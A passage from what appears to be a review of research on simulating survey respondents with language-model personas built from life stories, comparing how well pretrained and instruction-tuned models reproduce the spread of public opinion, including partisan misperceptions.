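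On Pew surveys, this method came closer to the real spread of answers than earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups. Longer stories, written as interviews and checked for consistency by a tuned model, also reproduced American partisans' known tendency to exaggerate how negatively the other side views them. A persona that only repeated stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans would be less likely to reproduce this error.

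The life stories may account for some of the improvement, since most other studies use short labels or lists of traits. Giving the same stories to the pretrained and tuned versions of one model would show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding the later training. Pretrained models also represent some groups poorly, such as older and very religious people in OpinionQA. A model trained on little text by such people may write unconvincing stories about them, even if a researcher carefully matches the stories to respondents.

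Whether a tuned or pretrained model is better probably depends on the task. Cintas and colleagues chose tuned models because they expected them to follow personas more closely, and Liu and colleagues found that RLHF models were the easiest to steer towards a stated opinion. Following a persona closely is useful for predicting how one politician will vote, but the variety in a pretrained model's answers matters more for estimating how divided a party's supporters are. Many commercial chatbots are available only in tuned form, so researchers who want pretrained models are mostly limited to open ones.
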